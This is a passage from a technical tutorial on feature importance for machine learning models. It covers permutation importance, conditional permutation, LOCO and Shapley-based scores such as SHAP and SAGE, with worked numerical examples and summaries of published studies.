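2. Shuffle column j among the rows, leaving the other columns and the labels in place.
3. Run the model again and record the new average loss, eⱼ.
4. Take the difference eⱼ − e₀ or the ratio eⱼ / e₀ as the score.
5. Repeat with fresh shuffles, average the results, restore the column and move on to the next one.

In the earlier loan example, replacing missed payments with random draws raised the squared error from 0.15 to 0.21, a difference of 0.06 or a ratio of 1.4. For a single model, the difference and the ratio rank the features identically. The ratio doesn't depend on the units of the label, but it is undefined for a model that makes no errors. With 10,000 loans, 30 columns and ten shuffles per column, the procedure requires about three million predictions and no retraining.

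These importance scores depend on the choice of loss. According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, Breiman first used the misclassification rate, but he and Cutler later judged it too volatile for data with many variables. They recommended the margin, the probability of the true class minus the highest probability among the other classes. If shuffling lowers the probability of the true class from 0.95 to 0.55 in a two-class problem, the margin falls from 0.90 to 0.10, but the misclassification rate doesn't change.

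### Test data and training data

Each tree in a random forest learns from a random sample of the rows, and Breiman computed the importance scores only on the rows left out of that sample. For other models, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, recommend separate test data, or cross-validation if the dataset is small. They cite an experiment in which computing the scores on training data made pure noise features look important.

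An extreme case shows why. Suppose the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1, and the only feature is a random serial number. A model that memorises the label for each serial number has a training error of 0. Shuffling the serial numbers makes the model predict the label of a random other row, which is wrong half the time, so the mean squared error rises to 2. On new rows the model's predictions are right only half the time, so its error is 2 both before and after shuffling. The feature's importance is therefore 2 on the training data and 0 on the test data.

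The training score correctly shows that the model used the serial number to fit its training labels. A developer can use the gap between the two scores to find features the model has overfitted to, but only the test score shows what a feature contributes to predictions for new customers.

### Shuffling compared with averaging

The faulty model from earlier, f = 2X₁ + X₂ with the label 2X₁, always has a squared error of 1. Shuffling X₁, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, leaves its value unchanged in half the rows, where the error stays at 1. In the other half, X₁ changes sign and the squared error becomes 9 or 25, which average 17. The overall error rises from 1 to (1 + 17)/2 = 9, so X₁ scores 8. Shuffling X₂ changes many outputs, but each one still differs from the label by 1, so X₂ scores 0.

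Averaging each feature out of the model gave scores of 4 and −1. The difference arises because shuffling averages the loss over the draws, while the earlier method took the loss of an averaged output. For squared error, the two are related by

average of (y − f)² = (y − average of f)² + variance of f

where the averages and the variance are over the draws. The variance is 4 when X₁ varies and 1 when X₂ varies, and adding these to 4 and −1 gives 8 and 0. If we average the output over K draws before computing the loss, the variance shrinks to 1/K of its size and the scores become 4 + 4/K and −1 + 1/K. Two programs that use different numbers of draws can therefore disagree about the same model.

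X₂ scores 0 under shuffling because it is unrelated to both X₁ and the label. The shuffled rows follow the same distribution as the original ones, so the expected loss of any model stays the same. Shuffling therefore cannot detect that such a feature makes a model worse, but averaging the feature out can, and here it gives X₂ a score of −1.

### Extrapolation under correlated features

Shuffling a column breaks its link to the label, as intended, but also its link to the other columns. Suppose two features are jointly Gaussian, each with a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. They differ by more than 1.5 in fewer than 0.1% of real rows, but in about 29% of rows after one of them is shuffled. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, argue that permutation scores therefore depend on how the model extrapolates to inputs unlike its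 training data. Their remedy is to fit at least one more model.

When one feature is an exact copy of another, as in the earlier example where X₂ equals X₁ and the label is 2X₁, the scores can take almost any value. Every model of the form aX₁ + (2 − a)X₂ predicts perfectly, but the permutation scores are 2a² for X₁ and 2(2 − a)² for X₂. Setting a = 2 gives scores of 8 and 0, a = 1 gives 2 and 2, and a = −3 gives 18 and 50.

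A feature can get a positive score even when the label is independent of all the features. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a model f = X₁ − X₂. If X₂ is a copy of X₁, the output is always 0. With standard Gaussian variables, shuffling X₁ raises the squared error from 1 to 3, so X₁ scores 2.

Because a feature's importance depends on the model, Fisher and colleagues report a range, from the lowest to the highest reliance on the feature among all models of a given kind whose error is close to the best. For a simulated dataset of 300 points, for example, they identified the accurate polynomial classifiers that relied least and most on X₁. A wide range means that the data don't determine how much an accurate model has to rely on the feature.

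Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, instead restrict which values can replace the real ones. One of their proposals uses knockoffs, which are artificial columns that imitate how the real columns depend on one another but carry no extra information about the label. They report that their methods reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

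### Conditional permutation and LOCO

*Conditional permutation* uses conditional removal instead of ordinary shuffling:

CFIⱼ = E[ℓ(f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ), Y)] − E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

X₋ⱼ contains all features except j, and X̃ⱼ is a draw from the distribution of feature j given X₋ⱼ. One way to draw X̃ⱼ is to predict feature j from the other features, shuffle only the prediction errors, and add them back to the predictions. Suppose the other features predict incomes of 30,000 and 60,000 for two customers who actually earn 34,000 and 55,000. The errors are +4,000 and −5,000, and swapping them gives replacement incomes of 25,000 and 64,000. Ordinary shuffling could give the first customer 55,000 and the second 34,000.

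Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2026), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, prove that this procedure approaches the correct conditional distribution if the predictions are accurate and the errors are independent of the other columns. Gaussian data meet the second condition, but incomes may not, because they could vary more among customers with high predicted incomes.

*LOCO*, short for leave-one-covariate-out, retrains the model without the feature, using the same learning procedure:

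LOCOⱼ = E[ℓ(f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ), Y)] − E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here f₋ⱼ is the retrained model. The table compares the methods on the examples above, where the label is always 2X₁. Each pair gives the scores of X₁ and X₂, assuming that retraining produces the best possible model.

| Method | 2X₁ + X₂, independent features | 2X₁, independent features | aX₁ + (2 − a)X₂, copied feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | (8, 0) | (8, 0) | (2a², 2(2 − a)²) |
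| Conditional permutation | (8, 0) | (8, 0) | (0, 0) |
| LOCO | (3, −1) | (4, 0) | (0, 0) |

For the correct model, 2X₁, conditional permutation gives X₁ twice its LOCO score. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) shows that this relationship holds whenever the loss is squared error and the model equals the conditional mean. The LOCO score then measures how much the best prediction still varies once the other features are known, and so does half the conditional permutation score.

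### Associations with the label

A scientist may use these scores to learn about the data rather than the model. Ewald and colleagues distinguish two questions about a feature: whether it is informative about the label by itself, and whether it adds information when all the other features are known. A doctor asks the first to find out which biomarkers are related to a disease, and the second to decide whether a test is worth doing when the other results are already available. The table gives the conditions under which a non-zero score can be used to answer each question.

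| Score | What a non-zero value shows | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | The feature is informative by itself | The feature is independent of the others among cases with the same label |
| Conditional permutation | The feature adds information to the others | Draws from the true conditional distribution |
| LOCO | The feature adds information to the others | Both models are the best possible, under squared error or log loss |

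The condition for permutation importance is strict. Suppose the label is 1 if exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, and 0 otherwise. Neither coin alone helps predict the label, but shuffling one of them makes a perfect model wrong half the time. The coins are independent overall, but once the label is known, each coin determines the other. One can test a feature by itself with what Ewald and colleagues call leave-one-covariate-in, which compares a model trained on that feature alone with a constant prediction.

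A score of zero is harder to interpret, because the model may have missed a real association. Even the best model under squared error ignores any feature that affects only the label's spread and not its average. For all the methods in the table, a zero rules out the corresponding association only if the model is the best possible under log loss. Permutation importance also requires further independence conditions.

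Ewald and colleagues tested the methods on 10,000 simulated cases with five features. X₂ was a near copy of X₁, X₄ was a near copy of X₃, and the label was X₄ + X₅ + X₄X₅ plus noise. Permutation importance missed X₃, which is informative by itself, probably because the models relied on X₄ instead. With a linear model that allowed interactions, it also gave importance to X₁ and X₂, which have no connection to the label. The fitted model contained 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, which almost cancels in real rows, but shuffling X₁ alone adds about 0.26 to the squared error, compared with a test error of only 0.0103.

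Conditional permutation and LOCO both singled out X₅, which Ewald and colleagues describe as the only feature that adds information to the others. Strictly, X₄ also adds information, since the label depends on it and X₃ doesn't fully determine it. If the noise in X₄ has a standard deviation of 0.1, the near copy X₃ reduces the true LOCO score of X₄ to about 0.02, compared with 2.01 for X₅.

### Credit for shared information

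Correlation also lowers the LOCO scores of equally useful features, as with the bank's two income columns. Suppose Y = X₁ + X₂, where each feature has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Together they account for a variance of 3.8, but each has a LOCO score of only 0.19. Du and colleagues consider such scores suitable for deciding which features to collect, but not for describing which columns carry the predictive signal.

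Their alternative transforms the features into independent ones, scores those, and distributes the credit among the original features. For linear models with Gaussian features, it reduces to a known formula, which gives 1.9 each to X₁ and X₂ in this example. But if the label is X₁ alone, the formula gives 0.595 to X₁ and 0.405 to X₂, although X₂ adds nothing once X₁ is known.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) proposes an axiom that excludes such results. It requires a feature's score to be zero exactly when the feature adds no information about the label beyond what the other features provide. Conditional SAGE violates this axiom. When Y = βX₁ and the correlation between X₁ and X₂ is 0.6, it gives X₂ 18% of the explained variance. LOCO satisfies the axiom under the paper's assumptions, which include additive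 noise and no feature that is an exact function of the others. A perfect model does not use features that add nothing, so even ordinary shuffling would give them a score of zero. In practice, the false positives come from imperfect models such as the one with the stray 0.36 terms.

The axiom suits a scientist who wants the smallest set of useful predictors, but not a bank that wants to know which of its columns could replace income, because a good substitute scores zero whenever income is available. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) argue in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* that sharing credit with a correlated substitute is not an error if the chosen measure defines importance that way.

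### How model error affects the scores

The excess risk of a model is the amount by which its expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, show that for LOCO

estimated score − true score = excess risk of f₋ⱼ − excess risk of f + sampling error

The sampling error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of cases. Complex models often approach the best possible loss more slowly, so the excess risks can outweigh the sampling error. SAGE has a similar formula, with a weighted sum over many sets of features. Permutation and conditional permutation run the same model before and after permuting a feature, so its excess risk cancels. The model's errors still affect these scores, but in a different way.

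A developer who has trained several models must decide whether to average their scores or to average their outputs and score the result. The choice can change the LOCO score. Suppose the label is 2X₁ and two faulty models predict 2X₁ + X₂ and 2X₁ − X₂. Each model gives X₁ a LOCO score of 3, so the average score is also 3. The average of their outputs is 2X₁, which gives the true score of 4. The permutation score of X₁ is 8 either way.

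Paillard and colleagues tested both strategies on three standard simulated problems with 20 features, repeating each comparison with 100 random seeds. With neural networks and 512 cases, evaluating the averaged model gave more accurate LOCO scores on all three problems and separated relevant from irrelevant features better. The choice of strategy made little difference to conditional permutation.

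They also predicted the body mass index of 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study, from proteins in their blood. Of 2,922 proteins, they kept the 50 most strongly related to body mass index. Averaging ten models raised the share of variance explained from 0.54 to 0.62. LOCO on the averaged model highlighted two proteins, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, which have known links to insulin and fat mass. When they averaged the LOCO scores instead of the models, the error bars for these proteins largely overlapped zero. The known biology supports the result, but the true scores are unknown, so we can't tell how accurate the estimates are. The scores also measure what each protein adds to the other 49, not to all the other proteins in the original 2,922.

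Conditional permutation has another advantage for features that add nothing. In *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the scores of such features approach zero if either the model learns to ignore them or the conditional draws become accurate, a property they call double robustness. In the simulation by Ewald and colleagues, accurate draws would have kept X₁ close to X₂ and made the 0.36 terms harmless. If the weights on those terms had been 0.036 instead, even ordinary shuffling would have added only 0.0026 to the error. LOCO lacks this property because it subtracts the errors of two separately trained models that may not match. Double robustness covers only features with a true score of zero, so it doesn't show that conditional permutation ranks the useful features correctly.

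### Confidence intervals and tests

The simplest confidence interval for a LOCO score uses the differences in loss on individual test rows. Suppose dropping a column raises the loss by 0.01 on average over 1,000 loans, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across the differences. The standard error is 0.1/√1,000 ≈ 0.003, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.004 to 0.016. This interval describes these two trained models. To estimate how important the feature would be after training on other samples, the developer has to retrain on resampled data and correct for the overlap between the samples, as Ewald and colleagues explain.

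For conditional permutation, an analyst can apply a paired t-test to the differences in loss. PIMP tests permutation scores by repeatedly shuffling the labels, retraining the model and recomputing the scores, which shows what scores to expect when no feature is informative. Testing 30 uninformative features at the 5% level produces 1.5 false positives on average, so the analyst also needs to correct for multiple tests.

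The usual formula for the variance of the estimate fails when a feature's true score is zero, so a test that relies on it can produce more false positives than its stated level allows. Reyero Lobo and colleagues therefore correct the variance before testing conditional importance.

Splitting the data leaves fewer rows for training. *LOCO-AdaMP* (Cheng and Zheng, 2026) builds on a method that avoids this by averaging many small models, each trained on a random subset of rows and columns called a minipatch. To compute the loss for a loan without the income column, the method averages only the models whose minipatches include neither that loan nor that column, so it needs no further training.

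Random subsets work poorly when few features matter. If 5 of 500 features are informative and each minipatch contains 20, about 81% of the minipatches contain none of the informative ones. Cheng and Zheng therefore sample features with high LOCO scores more often, which improved predictions in their simulations, especially with 500 features. They prove that the intervals remain valid for large samples even though the method uses the same data to choose features and to score them. The intervals describe the averaged model, so a bank can't use them for a different model it already runs.

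### A simulation with tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a network trained in advance on many tables. It receives labelled rows as context and predicts new rows without further training, so LOCO only requires deleting a column from the context and the new rows. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested how well two such models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, recover the true importance of features, and compared them with three kinds of boosted trees and a penalised linear model.

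The simulations covered 48 scenarios, each repeated 50 times. The scenarios varied the number of training rows (200 or 1,000), the number of features (10 or 50), the correlation within pairs of features (0, 0.5 or 0.9) and the rule that produced the label. The features were Gaussian, so the true scores could be calculated exactly. The table gives averages for the two foundation models and the three kinds of trees. Its first row gives the share of truly informative features among the top-ranked ones. The rank correlations leave out features unrelated to everything else.

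| Measure | Foundation models | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time, nonlinear rule: share found | 0.91–0.94 | 0.77–0.85 |
| LOCO, nonlinear rule: rank correlation with true scores | 0.81–0.82 | 0.74–0.78 |
| LOCO, interactions only: rank correlation with true scores | 0.73–0.75 | 0.65–0.71 |
| SAGE, nonlinear rule: rank correlation with true scores | 0.80–0.81 | 0.79–0.82 |

The foundation models also predicted more accurately than the trees under every rule, so their better LOCO rankings are expected from the link between excess risk and LOCO error. Their advantage almost disappeared for SAGE, but Yasenov and Adams-Cohen computed SAGE on only 128 test rows and for only ten features, so sampling error may have hidden a difference. Better predictions didn't always mean better importance scores. With 1,000 rows, 50 features, a correlation of 0.9 and interactions only, LOCO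 found 67% and 57% of the relevant features with the two foundation models, but 75% with the trees.

The design may have put the trees at a disadvantage. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tuned them once on all the features and reused those settings after removing features, even for models with a single feature. They acknowledge that this could explain part of the gap. They also gave SAGE the true conditional distributions, which a bank would have to estimate. They didn't test permutation importance.

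## Shapley values for outputs and for losses: SHAP, LossSHAP and SAGE

LOCO and conditional permutation measure only what a feature adds to all the others. Shapley values also measure what it adds to smaller sets, from which its substitutes may be missing. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a game among its players. For a feature i and a value function v, the score is

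φᵢ(v) = Σ [s! (d − s − 1)! / d!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum covers every set S that lacks feature i, where s is the number of features in S and d is the total number of features. The fraction is the share of all d! orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one feature and 1/3 for the set of two.

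The scores have several useful properties:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(D) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.
- Monotonicity: if a feature adds at least as much to every set under one value function as under another, its score is at least as high.

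*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies this rule to a single prediction, and argued that SHAP is the only method of its kind with a set of desirable properties. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) lists three properties that are enough to determine it uniquely: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. These correspond to efficiency, dummy and monotonicity.

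### One rule for several behaviours

The Shapley formula applies whatever v measures, so a developer can keep it and change only the behaviour it explains. The table shows this for the earlier faulty model, f = 2X₁ + X₂, where the label is 2X₁.

| Method | Behaviour | v(none) | v(X₁) | v(X₂) | v(both) | Shapley values (X₁, X₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Output at (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | (2, 1) |
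| SHAP | Output at (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 | (2, −1) |
| LossSHAP | Minus the loss at (1, 1) | −4 | 0 | −1 | −1 | (2, 1) |
| LossSHAP | Minus the loss at (1, −1) | −4 | 0 | −9 | −1 | (6, −3) |
| SAGE | Minus the average loss | −4 | 0 | −5 | −1 | (4, −1) |
| Shapley effects | Variance of the output | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | (4, 1) |

In the SAGE row, adding X₁ to the empty set raises v from −4 to 0, and adding it to X₂ raises v from −5 to −1. Both contributions are 4, so X₁ scores 4. X₂ lowers v by 1 in either order, so it scores −1. The scores add up to 3, which is how much the two features together reduce the mean squared error, from 4 to 1.

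SAGE's scores are the averages of LossSHAP's because Shapley values are additive. The other two inputs mirror those in the table, so averaging the LossSHAP scores (2, 1) and (6, −3) gives the SAGE scores (4, −1).

LossSHAP gives X₂ a score of 1 at (1, 1), although its leave-one-out score there was −1. If X₂ comes first, it moves the output from 0 to 1, closer to the label of 2, and the squared error falls by 3. If it comes after X₁, it moves the output from 2 to 3, and the error rises by 1. The average reduction in error is 1, even though the model would have been exactly right without X₂. A developer deciding whether to drop the feature needs the leave-one-out score, because the other features will stay in the model.

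The output and loss scores at (1, 1) are both (2, 1) by coincidence, as the next input shows. Shapley effects and SAGE agree on X₁ but give X₂ opposite signs, because X₂ makes the output vary without making it more accurate.

### Four summaries of the same values

The choice of summary matters most when features work only in combination. For example, the function f = x₁ · x₂ · x₃, with input (1, 1, 1) and reference values of 0, outputs 1 if all three features are present and 0 otherwise. Covert and colleagues show that if LIME's linear model is fitted to all sets of features with no penalty on large coefficients, it can produce four different summaries, depending on how the sets are weighted.

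| Summary | Weights in the linear fit | Score of each feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Equal for sets that lack at most one feature, zero for the rest | 1 | 3 |
| Adding a feature alone | Equal for sets with at most one feature, zero for the rest | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | Shapley weights | 1/3 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | Equal for all sets | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Removing any feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each leave-one-out score is 1. Adding a feature to the empty set changes nothing. Under the Shapley rule, a feature contributes 1 only if it comes last, which happens in a third of all orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. The Banzhaf value, originally a measure of voting power, is the average of v over the sets that contain a feature minus the average over those that don't. Only one of the four sets that contain x₁ has the value 1, and every set without x₁ has the value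 0, so the Banzhaf value of x₁ is 1/4.

The fit with equal weights describes the prediction itself poorly. It predicts 1/2 with all three features present and −1/4, its constant term, with none, while the actual values are 1 and 0. The Shapley fit matches both actual values exactly.

On real data, the choice of summary can matter less. Covert and colleagues trained thousands of models on random subsets of features and measured the correlation between the total score of the included features and each model's performance. On the bank marketing data, the correlation was 0.994 for SAGE, 0.992 for permutation importance and 0.978 for LOCO. LOCO fell to 0.26 on credit data and −0.04 on breast cancer data, but permutation importance stayed within 0.01 of SAGE on all five datasets, even though the test suits Shapley values, which are designed so that their sums approximate v over all sets. On these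 results, a user with limited computing time has little reason to prefer SAGE to permutation importance.

### KernelSHAP

*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) observed that Shapley values fit LIME's form and justify a particular way of weighting the samples. KernelSHAP uses this to estimate them by regression:

1. Draw sets of features to keep.
2. Fill in the missing features from rows of the data, run the model and average the outputs to get v(S).
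3. Fit a linear model to these values, with one coefficient per feature, using the weights below.
4. Report the coefficients as the scores.

The weight of a set with s features is

π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)]

where C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full set, so the fit has to match v(∅) and v(D), which makes the scores add up correctly. With twelve features, a set of one feature has a weight of 1/12, which is 252 times the weight of a set of six.

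LIME gives more weight to sets that keep nearly all the features, but Shapley weights are the same for a set of one feature as for a set missing only one. The scores therefore depend as much on inputs that have almost nothing in common with the applicant's as on inputs that differ from hers in one column. KernelSHAP is thus "local" only in the sense that it explains one output.

### The cost of sampling

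An exact calculation needs v for all 2^d sets, so most software estimates the scores from a sample. KernelSHAP does this with a regression. Another common approach is to draw random orders of the features and average each feature's contribution. With twelve features, 1,000 orders and 100 rows to fill in the missing values, this second approach takes over a million model runs to explain one applicant.

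The error shrinks slowly as more orders are sampled. In the product example, a feature's contribution to a random order is 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is about 0.47. The standard error is 0.047 with 100 orders and 0.0047 with 10,000. Checking the sum of the scores doesn't detect this error, because the contributions within each order always add up to v(D) − v(∅). For example, a single random order would give scores such as (0, 1, 0), which have the correct total.

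Lundberg and colleagues estimated that, for a kidney disease model with 333 features, sampling methods would take almost two days of processor time to produce scores with little random error. Their TreeSHAP algorithm computes exact scores for tree ensembles. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with each extra feature.

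A developer who wants only the global scores doesn't need to compute LossSHAP for every row and average the results. SAGE's algorithm picks a row and a random order of the features, adds the features one by one, records each change in the loss, and repeats with another row. It doesn't fully explain any single row, but the averages of these changes converge to the global scores. Covert and colleagues found that averaging separate explanations took 100 to 10,000 times as many model runs, though they acknowledge that stopping each local explanation earlier would have narrowed the gap.

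SAGE's algorithm also has an error that more rows and orders don't remove. As with permutation importance, the scores depend on m, the number of draws averaged for each output. For f = 2X₁ + X₂, the expected scores are 4 + 1.5/m and −1 − 1.5/m, so one draw per set would give 5.5 and −2.5. Covert and colleagues used 512 background rows for several datasets, which would make the error in this example about 0.003.

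### A fault that the overall error hid

Lundberg and colleagues used LossSHAP to monitor a model that predicts how long a hospital procedure will take. The data covered 147,000 procedures at two hospitals over four years, with 2,185 features. They trained the model on the first year and ran it on the other three as if the hospitals were using it. They plotted each feature's contribution to the squared error over time. They explained the error itself rather than its negative, so a negative score in their plots means the feature reduces the error.

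To test the method, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 after about two-thirds of the records. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, because the two rooms handled only a small fraction of the procedures. (If a room handles 1% of procedures and its error rises by half, the overall error rises by about 0.5%.) But the score for room 6 changed clearly from negative to positive at the swap. Checking how often each value occurs could also miss such a fault if the two rooms are equally busy.

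The plots also revealed a real fault that nobody had noticed. The score for general anaesthesia rose sharply for a short period soon after the training year. The team checked the hospital's records and found that a broken link between two parts of the system had left the anaesthesia field blank for some procedures. The overall error also had brief spikes, but they were hard to tell from random variation.

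A third plot showed a gradual change in hospital practice rather than a fault in the data. Knowing that a patient was having a procedure for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, at first reduced the model's error but later increased it. New catheters and changes in staffing had made the procedure faster, so its predictions were out of date.

These examples are good evidence for explaining the loss by feature, but weaker evidence for the Shapley rule, since a leave-one-out score for the loss might have revealed the same faults with less computation. A hospital would also have to control false alarms, because testing all 2,185 features every week at the 1% level would produce about 22 of them a week. Hospitals have an advantage over banks because they know the true outcome as soon as the procedure ends.

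### What the axioms justify

Covert and colleagues point out that leave-one-out scores, the scores from adding a feature alone and Banzhaf values all satisfy symmetry, dummy and additivity, as Shapley values do. Of these four rules, only Shapley values also satisfy efficiency. People often defend Shapley values as the only scores with all the properties listed above, but that argument is persuasive only to someone who wants scores that divide up a total.

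The refused applicant may want scores that add up to her shortfall of 0.40 if she asks how it breaks down, but the total is irrelevant if she asks what would happen had one entry been different. Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete summary, but they accept that another rule may suit some uses better.

The Banzhaf value has its own version of efficiency, in which merging two features gives the combined feature the sum of their scores. Suppose a developer stores x₁ and x₂ from the product example as one column. The model now has two features, and each scores 1/2 under both the Banzhaf and Shapley rules. The Banzhaf values of x₁ and x₂ were 1/4 each, so their total is unchanged. Their Shapley values were 1/3 each, so their total falls from 2/3 to 1/2 although the model computes the same function. The score of x₃ rises to 1/2 under both rules, so a feature's score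 can depend on how the developer divides the other information into columns.

Lundberg and colleagues offer evidence that Shapley values match human intuition. They asked 33 people to divide the blame for a "sickness score" among fever, cough and headache in twelve simple scenarios. In one model, fever and cough added 2 points each, plus 6 more if both were present. A patient with both symptoms scores 10, and each symptom's Shapley value relative to a healthy person is 5, while its leave-one-out score would be 8. The Shapley methods agreed with the participants' consensus in all twelve scenarios.

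But asking people to divide blame for a score already suggests that their answers should add up to it. Fever and cough also have identical roles in all the models, and headache has no effect, so splitting the score equally among the relevant symptoms present would give the same answers. The study therefore can't show that people favour averaging over orders.

### Interactions hidden in a single score

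A Shapley value combines a feature's own effect with its share of any interactions. At (1, 1, 1), each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both the product x₁ · x₂ · x₃ and the average (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3. A reader can't tell the two models apart from these scores alone, even though setting one feature to 0 lowers the product from 1 to 0 and the average only to 2/3.

In reply, Lundberg and colleagues proposed SHAP interaction values, which score pairs of features as well as single features. In the loan example, this method splits the joint penalty of 0.10 into −0.05 for each feature, which leaves main effects of −0.10 for income and −0.20 for missed payments. The applicant can now see that each of the two entries makes the other count more against them.

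Pairwise interaction values aren't enough when three features interact. For the product, the formula gives each feature 1/4 for its interaction with each of the other two. Its Shapley value is 1/3, so its main effect is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. No feature has any effect by itself, so it would be wrong to read this negative value as harm done by the feature. Interaction values also take much more computation. With 333 features there are 55,278 pairs, and Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling their interaction values for the kidney model would take over three years of processor time.

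### Dependence on the removal method

The properties specify how to divide v, but not how to construct it. For the earlier model f = 2X₁, with label 2X₁ and X₂ a copy of X₁, SAGE gives scores of (4, 0) with marginal removal and (2, 2) with conditional removal. Both pairs satisfy every property, including the rule that a feature gets zero if it adds nothing, because the removal method determines whether X₂ adds anything.

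Covert and colleagues show that the total is the same for both kinds of removal. The model outputs its average prediction when it has no features and its usual prediction when it has them all, so v(∅) and v(D) are the same either way. The choice therefore affects only how the total is divided among the features. Conditional SAGE, for example, always gives equal scores to two perfectly correlated features. Replacing removed features with a fixed reference value can change the total as well, because the model's output at the reference may differ from its average prediction.

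Every summary in this section, including leave-one-out and Banzhaf scores, depends on the removal method just as Shapley values do, because they all start from the same v. The Shapley axioms therefore can't settle the dispute between marginal and conditional removal. A developer who reports SAGE scores of (2, 2) for two income columns has to say which kind of removal produced them, because under marginal removal those scores would mean that the model itself uses both columns.

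## From single predictions to regions and the whole dataset

A developer who has SHAP values for thousands of applicants usually wants to condense them into one score per feature. The averaging method determines what that score measures. The table shows the options for f = 2X₁ + X₂, where each feature is +1 or −1 with equal chance and the label is 2X₁.

| What he averages | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
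| Output scores | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute output scores | 2 | 1 |
| Squared output scores | 4 | 1 |
| Loss scores | 4 | −1 |
| Absolute loss scores | 4 | 2 |

The SHAP value of X₁ is +2 for half the inputs and −2 for the rest, so the signed values average to zero, even though X₁ moves the output more than X₂ does. Averaging absolute values or squares prevents this, and squares give more weight to rare, large effects.

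Covert and colleagues showed that the plain average of a feature's loss scores is its SAGE score, so the loss scores can keep their signs. Taking absolute values before averaging would be a mistake, because X₂ would score 2 even though it makes the model less accurate.

Averaging absolute values also makes sampling noise look like importance. Suppose a feature's true SHAP value is 0 for every applicant, but each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. The absolute values of the estimates then average about 0.04, however many applicants the developer includes, whereas the errors would cancel in a signed average.

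### Mean absolute SHAP as a global score

The standard SHAP bar chart of global importance shows each feature's mean absolute SHAP value. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, note that this score needs no labels. It is therefore a global output-based score, which measures how far a feature moves the prediction on average, not whether the prediction improves. In the example above, X₂ has a mean absolute SHAP value of 1, a permutation importance of 0 and a SAGE score of −1.

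Mean absolute SHAP can also be high for features that the model uses to overfit. *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests* describes two simulations, one in which no feature should have scored higher than another and one in which the label depended on X₂. In both, SHAP inflated the scores of features with many distinct values. These features give a decision tree more places to split, so the tree can use them to fit noise. As with the memorised serial numbers earlier, a loss-based score on test data would reveal the overfitting.

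### Dropping features with low scores

Many scientists keep the features with high mean absolute SHAP scores and discard the rest. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a feature can score exactly 0 even if the model depends on it. The paper's example uses data on a ring, but four points are enough to show the problem.

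Suppose the only inputs that occur are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally likely, and the model is f = X₁(1 − 4X₂²). The output equals X₁ for all four inputs. At (1, 0) the output is 1, and with marginal removal the value function is as follows:

- v(none) = 0
- v(X₁) = −1, because half the draws of X₂ are 0 and give an output of 1, while the others are ±1 and give −3
- v(X₂) = 0
- v(both) = 1

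X₁ contributes −1 when added first and +1 when added last, so its Shapley value is 0. It is also 0 at the other three inputs. X₂ gets all the credit, although the output for real inputs is X₁. The table compares this result with other scores for the same model, using squared error as the loss and X₁ as the label.

| Score | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP on the real rows | 0 | 0.5 |
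| Mean absolute SHAP after shuffling every column | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Permutation importance | 3 | 4 |
| LOCO | 0.5 | 0 |

A developer who trusted the first row would drop X₁ and keep X₂, which by itself does not predict the label. The first row gives this result because marginal removal creates impossible inputs, such as (1, 1), and the model's outputs on them offset the effect of X₁ on real inputs.

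As a simple remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column separately before computing the SHAP values. The average then includes the impossible inputs, where X₁ has large scores. They prove that if a feature's average is still small after this step, removing the feature has little effect on the model's output. The proof also covers KernelSHAP, even if its estimates are not close to the true Shapley values.

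The guarantee protects useful features but doesn't identify useless ones, since X₂ still scores 0.5. It also applies to the model's output, not its error. LOCO is a direct way to decide which columns to keep, but it requires retraining the model.

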